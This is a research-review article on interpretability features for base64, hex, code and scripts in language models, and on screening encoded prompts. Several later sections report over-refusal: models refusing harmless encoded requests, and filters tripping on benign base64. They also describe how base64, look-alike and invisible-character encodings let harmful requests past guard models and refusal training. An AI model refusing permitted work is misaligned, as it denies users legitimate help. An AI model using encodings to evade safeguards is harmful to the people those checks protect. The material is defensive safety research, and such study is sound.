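Neuronpedia, a public website, lists features from several open models, with automatic labels, the tokens each feature promotes most and its density (the share of tokens on which it is active). One feature from layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B is labelled both as "code fragments" and, more narrowly, as parts of hexadecimal numbers written in the style 0xNN. The feature is active on 0.008% of tokens, or about one in 12,500, which suits the narrower label better. Its top promoted tokens include "amines" and "radio", with weights of only 0.06 to 0.07. This is normal for an early Llama layer, where Liu and Deng found almost no features that promoted a coherent set of tokens.

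The same dictionary has at least two base64 features. Neuronpedia gives one the uninformative label "fv", but also describes it as active on long base64 strings, especially images embedded in web addresses. It describes the other as active on base64 in places such as PEM blocks, the text format for encryption keys and certificates. If these descriptions are right, this dictionary divides base64 by where it appears, unlike A/1, which separates letters, digits and encoded text. Comparing both features' activations on the same string, first inside a web address and then inside a PEM block, would test this.

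Gemma 2 27B has a hexadecimal feature at layer 10 with three consistent labels. According to Neuronpedia, most of its top promoted tokens are single digits, with weights between about 2.3 and 3.0. These weights may reflect a prediction of the next digit or the digit the model has just read. The second is possible because Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, and at an early layer the feature's direction may still contain much of the input digit's vector. Ablating the feature could distinguish the two explanations. The label is also based on little text. At a density of 0.004%, the page's 24,576 passages of 128 tokens would contain only about 126 active tokens.

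A feature that responds to the name of a format can also be mislabeled as responding to the format itself. Neuronpedia labels a feature at layer 34 of the same model "base64 encoding", but the tokens it promotes include "Sixty", "6", "encoder" and "encoded", so it may be active on text about base64 rather than on base64 itself. Similarly, a GPT-2 feature that Neuronpedia labels as references to the Arabic language promotes the English words "Arabic", "Hebrew" and "Persian". Its SAE takes the vectors before GPT-2's first layer, which depend only on the current token and its position, so the feature cannot be a context feature.

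For Gemma 3 27B, Neuronpedia lists a feature for base64 strings that is active on 0.001% of tokens, from a dictionary of 262,000 features at layer 16. It also lists a feature for "base64 and hex strings" that is active on 0.069% of tokens, from a dictionary a quarter of that size at layer 31. The broader feature is in the smaller dictionary, as expected from feature splitting, but the layers also differ, so we can't tell from this pair whether dictionary size or layer is responsible.

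### Where code and script features lie

Most recent work on programming languages has looked at neurons instead of SAE features. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 11 programming languages and English in CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each neuron by its language activation probability entropy (LAPE). To compute this, they took the share of tokens in each language on which the neuron is active, rescaled these shares to add up to 1, and calculated their entropy. A neuron active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all twelve scores ln 12, or about 2.5, so low scores indicate neurons that favour one or two languages.

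These neurons were most common in the bottom layers, with a smaller peak about three-quarters of the way up. Those exclusive to one programming language tended to be in the top layers. The method performed poorly on C# and Java, which resemble several other languages in the study.

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, found a more serious problem with LAPE by ablating the neurons it selected. Zeroing the "Java" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B slightly improved the Java code it wrote. Zeroing the "Python" neurons lowered its success rate on Python problems only from 46% to 43%, but on JavaScript problems from 41% to 26%. Related languages share keywords and loops, so a neuron's activity alone may be weak evidence of which language the model needs it for.

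They therefore scored each neuron by its activation times the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the neuron matters for predicting the code. To count as specific to a language, a neuron had to score at least 1.5 times as high on that language as on any other. Ablating these neurons mainly harmed performance on the intended language. Fewer than 0.7% of Llama's neurons qualified, including 4,656 for Python but only 315 for Go. Yin and colleagues found that the lower layers mainly encode the syntax of particular languages, while the middle layers represent what code means in a form that several languages share.

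The two studies are consistent with a model that recognises the programming language in its early layers, handles the meaning of the code in its middle layers, and returns to the language's syntax in its late layers, when it has to produce the next token. If so, a middle-layer SAE like those for Sonnet should be good at finding features such as addition and less good at finding features that identify the language as Go.

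For scripts, the results depend heavily on which features researchers count. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) applied LAPE to neurons and SAE features in Llama and Gemma models. They identified the features associated with a language in its usual script, then repeated the search with the same sentences in Latin letters. The Jaccard similarity between the two sets (shared features divided by features in either set) was typically below 0.3. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between SAE features stayed low at every layer. Shuffling the words had much less effect, and for languages with distinctive scripts the overlap often exceeded 0.7. Many apparent "Hindi features" may therefore be features for the Devanagari script.

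Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, found much more sharing in Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. In Gemma 3 models, the same sentence in the two scripts had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. If both sentences in a pair activate equally many features, they share about 73% of them, compared with 44% for unrelated sentences. The similarity between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

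These results are compatible because Verma and colleagues first selected features that favour one language, where script features should be concentrated, while Karne counted every active feature, including those for a sentence's meaning. A model can have a Cyrillic feature alongside many features that ignore the script. Karne also used only the last token of each of 30 sentences and their variants, so the study does little to identify features that stay active throughout a passage.

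Late layers seem to determine which script a model writes in. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on the same Hindi sentences in Devanagari and in Latin letters, then copied the output of individual attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) from one run to the other. Five heads between layers 20 and 30 (of 32) had the largest effects. Copying the outputs of all five from the Devanagari run at every step made the model answer in Devanagari every time. No comparable small group produced Latin script, which seems to depend on many weak contributions.

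Gurgurov and colleagues also trained probes to identify which of the two scripts a sentence used from its average activations. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and almost perfect in the later ones. The low accuracy in the early layers is surprising, because the two versions use different tokens and Verma and colleagues found little overlap from the first layers on. The evidence from the heads is stronger because it comes from changing the model's behaviour. It suggests looking in the later layers for features that control the output script, even if features that detect the input script occur much earlier.

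### Measuring how long a feature lasts

A standard SAE encodes each token's activations separately, and its loss does not reward a feature for staying active from one token to the next. A base64 feature can stay active throughout a string only because the model's activations contain similar information at each token.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, propose measuring this with the dot product of a feature's direction and the model's activations, which gives the strength of the signal in that direction even when the feature is inactive. They compare three averages: the signal on all tokens, on tokens where the feature is active, and on tokens τ positions after those.

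R(τ) = (signal τ tokens later − overall average) / (signal when active − overall average)

Suppose the signal averages 0.5 overall, 4.5 when the feature is active and 2.5 ten tokens later. R(10) is then (2.5 − 0.5)/(4.5 − 0.5), or 0.5, so half the increase remains.

Some of this persistence may come from grammar or from words within one sentence. To control for this, the researchers joined sentences from different documents, which kept each sentence intact but removed the wider context. In Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, the signal faded more slowly in real documents than in these mixtures. Earlier activations also helped reconstruct later tokens, but only when they came from the same document. Both results came from ordinary SAEs with no built-in memory.

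In a long base64 string, the next token is usually base64 too and can activate the feature by itself, so a high R(τ) would not show that the model retains earlier context. A better test is to end the string and measure how quickly the signal fades over the English that follows. The sentence control also needs adapting, because a base64 string has no sentences to separate. Cutting the strings into short pieces and placing them among unrelated prose would break up the context.

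R(τ) also doesn't show gaps in a feature's activity. For example, A/1/2357 is inactive on single digits, but the signal could stay high there. A researcher should therefore also record how many tokens pass before the feature becomes active, what share of the string it is active on, and how long it stays active after the string ends.

Features that are active on a large share of all tokens need separate treatment, because they can stay active throughout a base64 passage without being specific to base64. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that some of these features track a token's position or the current context, and concluded that they serve real functions. Comparing how often a feature is active inside and outside base64 is enough to distinguish these features from base64-specific ones.

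### SAEs that use neighbouring tokens

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reward features for staying active. They nest one dictionary inside another, as a Matryoshka SAE does, with 20% of the features in the inner, high-level group and the other 80% in a low-level group. A further term in the loss, called a contrastive loss, applies only to the high-level features. It asks for the activations on a token to be more similar to those on the previous token than to those from other texts in the batch:

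−log [ exp(s_same) / Σ exp(s) ]

Here s_same is the cosine similarity with the previous token of the same text, and the sum covers that token and its counterparts in the other texts. With one other text, a similarity of 0.9 to the same text and 0.1 to the other gives a loss of 0.37, while equal similarities give 0.69. The full loss also includes the same comparison in the other direction. Comparing with other texts prevents a trivial solution in which the high-level features are constant everywhere.

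In tests on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B with exam questions, probes on the new SAEs' features were much better than probes on standard SAEs' features at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from. They were about as good at identifying parts of speech. Detail about individual tokens is mostly in the low-level features, so anyone who reads only the high-level ones will miss most of it.

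Bhalla and colleagues probed for subject, context and grammar, not for base64, code or scripts. Their loss should favour a base64 feature that stays active on digits as well as letters. But it also rewards similar activations on both sides of a switch from English prose to base64, which could blur the boundary. Because training rewards steady features, finding a steady base64 feature is, as with Matryoshka SAEs, weak evidence that the model has a single unit for base64.

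Persistent SAEs don't decide in advance which features should last. Luo and colleagues give each feature a state h that carries over from one token to the next:

h(t) = λ h(t − 1) + (1 − λ) a(t)

Here a(t) is the feature's activation on the current token, and λ is a number between 0 and 0.999 that the SAE learns separately for each feature. The decoder reconstructs the model's activations from the states. If carrying a feature forward improves the reconstruction, training raises its λ.

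The formula also implies that a slow feature's state lags behind its activation. If a base64 feature has the same activation on every token of a string, its state rises only gradually toward that activation. After the string ends, the state takes as long to fall by half as it took to reach half of that activation.

| λ | Tokens to reach half strength | Strength after 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | almost 100% |
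| 0.9 | 7 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 18% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 2% |

A feature with a λ of 0.99 would barely respond to a short key and would stay partly active well into the next paragraph. It could help recognise a long encoded file but not find where the file begins. The token-by-token activation a(t) can still be used for that.

In the experiments, most features were fast, and only a small group had a high λ. Reconstruction was about as good as with the strongest standard SAEs. The slowest features, chosen without any labels, predicted a passage's subject nearly as well as features chosen with subject labels. Slow features also kept malicious instructions detectable when they were hidden in long texts. These tests don't show whether base64 or code would get slow features. Base64 might not need them, since almost every token in a base64 string identifies the format.

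Turn-averaged SAEs discard the order of tokens. In a preliminary report in *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and trained an SAE to reconstruct the average. With 50 active features per token, a turn of 500 tokens has 25,000 activations to read, compared with 50 in the averaged version.

A comparison of the averaged SAE with a standard SAE used the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Given a turn's features, the judge picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with the averaged SAE and 95% of the time with the standard one. The standard SAE's features often point to particular words. When asked which set of features described the turn more completely, the judge preferred the averaged SAE's 77% of the time. In one example, the assistant wrongly gives 95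 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest standard features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

Der and colleagues report no test on base64, code or scripts. Averaging should work well when a whole turn is encoded and badly when only a short string in a long message is. If 20 of 1,000 tokens are base64, the average contains only 2% of the base64 signal of a fully encoded turn, and it doesn't show where the string was.

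To compare all these methods on formats, a researcher could insert base64 strings of 5, 20 and 200 tokens into English text and measure how soon each method's best base64 feature responds, how much of the string it covers and how long it stays active afterwards. The comparison should include a moving average of the base64 features in an ordinary SAE. Luo and colleagues found that adding such an average to a trained SAE worked less well than learning the features and their timescales together, but they evaluated the method as an SAE, and detecting base64 is a simpler task.

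## What the features show about encoded inputs and their screening

A language model that receives a base64 string may recognise the format without being able to decode the string. It may also decode the string and, if the text is a harmful request, apply its safety training and refuse, as it would if the request were in plain English. Recognising, decoding and refusing are separate abilities, so evidence that a model has one does not show that it has the next.

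A base64 feature is evidence only that the input contains base64. A/0/45, the only base64 feature in the smallest dictionary, seems to be active on every token of a base64 string, so we can't tell from its activation what the string encodes.

A/1/1544 responds to base64 that encodes ASCII text. This is a finer distinction, but a network can make it without decoding anything. Because every ASCII byte begins with a 0 bit, three particular bits in each group of four characters are always 0. In random data, all three are 0 in about one group out of eight, so five groups in a row (20 characters) fit the pattern by chance about once in 33,000 cases. Tokens such as ICAgICAg, which encodes six spaces, make the distinction even easier.

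### An experiment that would show decoding

Evidence that a model has decoded a text must link the encoded version to the plain one. For example, if the model has recovered a sentence about a ship leaving a harbour from a base64 string, features for ships and harbours should be active while it processes the string, even though the string and the sentence share no tokens.

Karne's comparison of Serbian sentences in Latin and Cyrillic letters is a good template for such a test, because the two versions also share no tokens. Average similarity was 0.58 between the same sentence in the two scripts and about 0.54 between a sentence and its paraphrase in the same script, so changing the script altered the active features slightly less than rewording did. A paraphrase in the other script scored 0.47, well above the baseline for unrelated sentences. The paraphrases also make memorisation a less likely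 explanation, because a sentence and its paraphrase in the other script would rarely occur together in the training text.

A base64 version could compare the features active on a plain sentence with those active on four kinds of string.

| String | What the overlap with the plain sentence measures |
|---|---|
| Base64 of the same sentence | Shared content, plus anything that all text has in common |
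| Base64 of a paraphrase | Shared meaning, with different letters |
| Base64 of an unrelated sentence of the same length | The baseline for encoded text |
| Base64 of random bytes of the same length | The baseline for the format alone |

The overlap is meaningful only when compared with the baselines. Suppose 60 features are active on each input, and 40 of those active on the base64 string concern its format. Even if the model decodes the string perfectly and the other 20 are all active on the plain text too, the Jaccard similarity is only 20/100, or 0.2. It helps to choose the content features in advance from plain text and look only for those.

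The comparison should cover every layer. In the first layers, the encoded sentence should overlap with its plain version no more than with an unrelated sentence, because they share no tokens. If the model decodes the string, the overlap with the plain version should become the larger of the two in a later layer. If it is larger from the start, that would suggest a flaw in the test, such as a difference in length. The sentences should also be new, since a model may have memorised the base64 form of a phrase like "Hello World". Adding one or two letters to the start of a sentence before encoding it shifts the byte alignment and so changes the base64 characters. Content features that survive this change are better evidence of a general decoding procedure.

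The model might still not use the shared features, so the last step is to ablate them while it answers a question about the encoded sentence and see whether its answers get worse. Karne recommends the same step for the Serbian features.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. Karne recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence, but a model might decode different parts of a string at different tokens. It might also decode nothing until it starts to write its answer, and then decode the string piece by piece. In that case the content features would be inactive on the string itself, even though the model can decode it.

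### Probes on encoded prompts

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment with probes instead of SAE features. They studied two guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which are separate models that label prompts safe or unsafe. They trained a probe on each guard's activations to distinguish 100 harmful plain-text prompts from 100 harmless ones on matching topics. They then applied the probe, without retraining, to the same prompts in 19 encodings. If it still worked, the guard's activations would seem to contain the decoded content.

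Most of the apparent successes were false. An ordinary significance test suggested that the probe worked on 17 of the encodings in Llama Guard and 12 in WildGuard, but the models from which the guards were built could not decode at least 10 of those 17 and at least 7 of those 12. One cause was prompt length, which averaged 86 characters for harmful prompts and 74 for harmless ones. Encoding preserves this difference, so a probe can do fairly well by tracking length alone.

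Allowing for length reduced the counts to six and seven. The researchers then required the probe to do clearly better than it did on encodings the underlying model could not read, and tested it on prompts it had not been given in plain text. This left three and four encodings. The largest effect in their first analysis, on a simple letter-shifting cipher, disappeared.

Base64 was not among the encodings that passed. Both guards labelled all 100 harmful base64 prompts safe, and it is unknown whether they had decoded any of them. Zhang and colleagues classify base64 as unmeasured because a linear probe at two positions in the prompt could miss content that the guard stores in another form or at another token.

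The result was clearest for 100 harmful prompts with invisible characters between the letters. Llama Guard blocked 83 of them and WildGuard blocked 71. The probe detected harmful content in about 8 of the prompts that Llama Guard labelled safe and about 7 of those that WildGuard labelled safe. In these cases, the guards seem to have represented the harmful content without acting on it, although the researchers did not test whether the guards' decisions could have used the information that the probe found.

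An SAE version of the experiment would need the same precautions, because features that differ between encoded harmful and encoded harmless prompts may reflect only the length of the strings.

### How well models decode base64

A simpler test is to ask a model to decode a string and check the answer. *Base64Bench*, a benchmark from October 2025, had models encode and decode 1,700 strings of 34 kinds, from common words to long random keys, without tools or written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7%, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning got 65.8%.

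Models with about 8 billion parameters could encode or decode little beyond some common words, which suggests that they had memorised particular pairs of plain and encoded text. Memorisation cannot explain the best results, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which exactly decoded 58% of random strings of about 130 characters and exactly encoded 42%. It had probably learned at least part of the general procedure. No model could encode random strings of 1,700 characters or more.

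All of these models are now more than a year old. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (October 2026), Tailor, Pan and colleagues reported near-perfect decoding by three smaller commercial models. From 87 texts that each contained a base64 message, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 86 messages, and GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered all 87. Each model also recovered between 53 and 55 of 56 hexadecimal messages. These results show that current models can read base64 that is in plain view, although the task was easier than *Base64Bench* in some ways, since the researchers told the models which encoding to expect and ignored capitals and punctuation when scoring.

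Partial credit can make decoding look better than it is. According to *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025), gibberish scores about 0.18 out of 1 on a common measure of character-by-character similarity and about 0.82 on BERTScore, which compares meaning. In one example, a model decoding a sentence from a letter-shifting cipher turned the opening, "Patients with hypertension", into "patience with your expectations" and then got most of the rest right. A model that recovers a few words can guess the others, so exact matches on unpredictable text are the safest evidence of decoding.

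Small open models sometimes respond as if they had decoded a string when they have not. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, tested five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests, each in plain text and six altered forms. In base64, the models misunderstood 65.6% of the requests and gave harmful help with only 0.13% (2 of 1,500 responses). They often claimed to have decoded the message and then answered a harmless request they had made up. Mistral 7B responded to a request for ransomware with the opening lines of Hamlet and to another harmful request with a recipe for tomato sauce, while Gemma 3 4B offered plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party.

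These models had evidently recognised that the text was encoded, and the surrounding instructions also asked them to decode it, but they had not recovered its content. Maddula traced the 343 plain requests that had received harmful help. When the same requests were encoded in base64, 299 led to misunderstandings, 34 to safe responses and 10 to responses too unclear to classify. A test that counted only harmful answers would have recorded a large improvement in safety, even though most of the change came from models misunderstanding the requests.

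Llama 3.1 8B is a good example of a model that recognizes base64 but can't decode it. Neuronpedia lists at least two base64 features for it. But in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that the chat version could not decode base64 and left the model out of that part of their study. The two larger models they tested, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, could partly decode it.

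Their study was mainly about how models produce harmful answers. The researchers collected harmful requests and answers to them from versions of the models whose refusals they had disabled. They estimated how much each weight contributed to those answers and to ordinary tasks, then zeroed the weights that were important only for the harmful answers. These made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or roughly 70,000 to 140,000 weights in a model with 14 billion.

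The researchers chose the weights without using any base64, but removing those weights also reduced harmful answers to base64 requests. The scores below run from 0 (harmless or a refusal) to 1 (fully harmful).

| Model | Average harm score | After pruning | Responses scoring above 0.3 | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.139 | 0.016 | 20.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.112 | 0.027 | 17.8% | 3.1% |

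The average scores fell by 88% and 76%. This suggests that once a model has decoded a request, it produces a harmful answer using much the same weights as it would for a plain request. The result does not show where in the model the decoding takes place. Pruning also made the models refuse more often in general, which could lower the scores, as could damage to their decoding. Testing the pruned models on harmless base64 would separate these explanations.

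### Refusing encoded requests

If a model can decode a harmful request but its safety training covers only ordinary text, it may answer an encoded request that it would refuse in plain English. Counting refusals of harmful encoded requests is not enough to test for this, because a model that refuses everything in an unusual format will score perfectly.

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested harmless requests in the same encodings. None of their four models, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, could read base64, so the main results are for text in which look-alike characters from other alphabets replace ordinary letters. The table gives the share of requests that each model refused.

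| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Look-alike, harmful | Look-alike, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

When requests were written in look-alike text, Llama refused harmful and harmless ones equally often, so its refusals did not depend on harm. It could decode the text when asked, so the problem was not simply a failure to read it. Qwen still distinguished harmful from harmless requests fairly well. Mistral refused far more harmful requests than it did in plain text, but it also refused 63% of the harmless ones. All four models seem to handle the look-alike text well when judged on harmful requests alone.

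The researchers also put readable text inside the same instructions that accompanied the encoded requests. On two of the four models, those instructions accounted for most of the lost ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, while on a third, the encoded characters did. A feature study should therefore present the encoded string both with and without the words that identify it as encoded, since features for talk about encodings can be active on those words alone.

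The effect also depends on the encoding. With letters from Unicode's mathematical bold alphabet, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, so it partly distinguished the two. Mistral could not read this alphabet and refused every request written in it.

These results make some of Maddula's figures hard to interpret. About a third of all responses to base64 counted as safe, and 83% of Gemma 2 9B's did. Short refusals counted as safe whether or not the model had understood the request, and the study included no harmless requests for comparison. Gemma may have decoded the requests and refused them as harmful, or it may refuse most base64 that comes with instructions to decode it, harmful or not.

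Post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, helps only partly. Zhang and colleagues followed one published series of training steps on the same base model. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points in encoded text, so encoded requests remained about as far behind as before. Viewed alone, the change in the refusal rate for harmful encoded requests, from 99% to 94%, looks like a slight decline.

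### Screening prompts with SAE features

A developer can also screen prompts by training a classifier on the model's internal activity. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) compared two such classifiers on prompts related to biological weapons. One used SAE features and the other used the raw activations from which the SAE computes them. Both took input from the residual stream at the middle of the model and used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a learned weight and adds up the results.

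The training prompts were synthetic, and one test set consisted of synthetic prompts translated into several languages and encodings, including Korean, Hebrew and base64. On this set, the feature classifier had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the classifier using raw activations. This means that, given a harmful and a harmless prompt, the feature classifier ranked the harmless one as more likely to be harmful about 4% of the time, compared with about 10% for the other classifier. The feature classifier's advantage was larger than on the same prompts before translation.

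A plausible reason is that some features respond to a topic in many languages, so a weight learned from English also works in Korean. For base64, this would require the model to have decoded at least part of the string. The 0.96 figure does not show that it had, because it covers all the languages and encodings together. If a tenth of the prompts were in base64 and the classifier guessed on those (AUC 0.5) but was perfect on the rest, the average across prompts would still be 0.95. A separate score for base64, on harmful and harmless prompts of equal length, would settle whether the model had decoded any of it.

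The way feature activations were combined across tokens made a large difference to the classifiers. The last-token method uses only the features active on the prompt's final token, while max-pooling takes each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. If a feature for dangerous pathogens reaches 8 in the middle of a prompt and is 0 on the last token, max-pooling gives 8 and the last-token method gives 0. Max-pooling also keeps feature activations from an encoded string that ends well before the prompt does. With max-pooling, the feature classifiers beat those using raw activations on every synthetic test set.

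Max-pooling also has drawbacks. It gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, and so more chances to learn patterns that hold only in the training data. It also picks up more accidental activations in longer prompts. A feature that is active by accident on one token in 1,000 will appear at least once in about 5% of prompts with 50 tokens and 18% of those with 200. Base64 usually takes more tokens than the text it encodes, so encoding a prompt could increase its accidental activations. On the one test set labelled "human", the last token worked better than max-pooling, and on Claude 3 Sonnet raw activations slightly outperformed features.

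The feature classifier's weights also revealed a problem in the synthetic data. The classifier counted a feature for academic formatting instructions strongly towards "harmless", because those instructions mostly accompanied harmless requests in the training prompts. The same pattern misled the classifier based on raw activations, but the team could find it only because the features were readable.

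Other factors make it hard to credit the results to the SAE alone. The team trained the dictionaries on extra biology text, which improved results on all but the human test set. A classifier trained only on the SAE's reconstruction error did about as well as one trained on the features, possibly because the L1 penalty makes activations too small and so leaves traces of every feature in the error. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues present the work as preliminary and describe raw activations as a strong, simpler alternative.

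### Features that identify the dataset

The formatting feature is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right label in the training data for the wrong reason. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how common shortcuts are in classifiers that detect harmful requests and other attacks, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. Many of the collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a classifier could often get the label right by recognising the collection. Another classifier, trained to identify a prompt's collection from SAE features, was right 96.6% of the time.

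Fomin looked for shortcuts by retraining the classifier repeatedly, leaving out a different collection each time, and comparing each feature's new weight with its original one. If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.06 when one collection is left out, it retains only 3% of its original weight, so nearly all of that weight depended on the missing collection. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if leaving out any one collection reduced its weight to less than half the original.

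By this standard, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights (14 features) were shortcuts in Llama 3.1 8B, and 44% were in Gemma 3 27B. Stricter and looser cutoffs gave shares from 14% to 56%. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were clearly more common in harmful prompts than in harmless ones, so a simple comparison of the two groups would not have identified them as shortcuts.

A base64 feature could easily become a shortcut of this kind. If most of the base64 in the training data comes from one collection of attacks, the classifier will learn that base64 means harm. Leaving that collection out would expose the dependence, and adding harmless base64 to the training data would reduce it.

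Fomin's results also limit how far the advantage of features in the 2024 study can be generalised. On collections that the classifier had not seen, raw activations from Llama had an AUC of 0.912 and SAE features 0.838. In Gemma, features did better, with 76% accuracy against 68% for raw activations. Fomin used the last token of the user's message instead of max-pooling, which may explain part of the difference from the 2024 study. Fomin also tested on prompts from new sources, which differ from the training prompts in more ways than the 2024 study's translations did.

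Shortcuts do not explain the whole loss of accuracy on new collections. When Fomin removed Llama's 14 shortcut features, the AUC changed by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried much the same information. Deleting a base64 feature from a classifier may likewise have little effect if features for mixed capitals or rare tokens remain.

### Harmless base64

Base64 is common in ordinary email attachments, images embedded in web pages, certificates and configuration files. If one in 1,000 messages with base64 is harmful, a perfect base64 detector used as a harm detector will flag 999 harmless messages for each harmful one. Raising the threshold won't help, because the feature responds to the format and there is no reason to expect it to activate more strongly on harmful strings.

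The same problem arises when a base64 feature is one of many inputs to a classifier. Suppose the classifier gives the feature a weight of 0.5 and its activation is 6. This adds 3 to the log-odds of harm, which multiplies the odds by about 20. The estimated chance that a prompt is harmful could then rise from 2% to 29%, even though its content had not changed.

Similar false alarms already occur. *Base64Bench* excluded Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 because they refused the task or set off Anthropic's output filters too often, although all the strings were harmless. The format may not have been the only cause, since many of the strings imitated passwords and private keys, and making them less realistic reduced the refusals.

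The two guards in *Unread or Unenforced?* let every harmful base64 prompt through, and the paper reports little evidence that either guard reacts to text merely because it looks encoded. Adding a format detector would have caught those prompts, but it would also have flagged all 100 harmless base64 prompts.

A format detector is more useful for deciding what to decode. An ordinary program can decode base64 exactly, without a key, and a guard can then read the plain text. According to *Unread or Unenforced?*, an earlier system, DecipherGuard, repaired much of the weakness to encoded prompts by decoding them before classification. A simple search for long runs of base64 characters may find the strings as reliably as an SAE feature, and it doesn't need the model's activations. If the decoded bytes are an image, a compressed file or encrypted data, a text classifier still can't judge them, so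 the screen needs a tool for that type of file or a rule for content it can't read.
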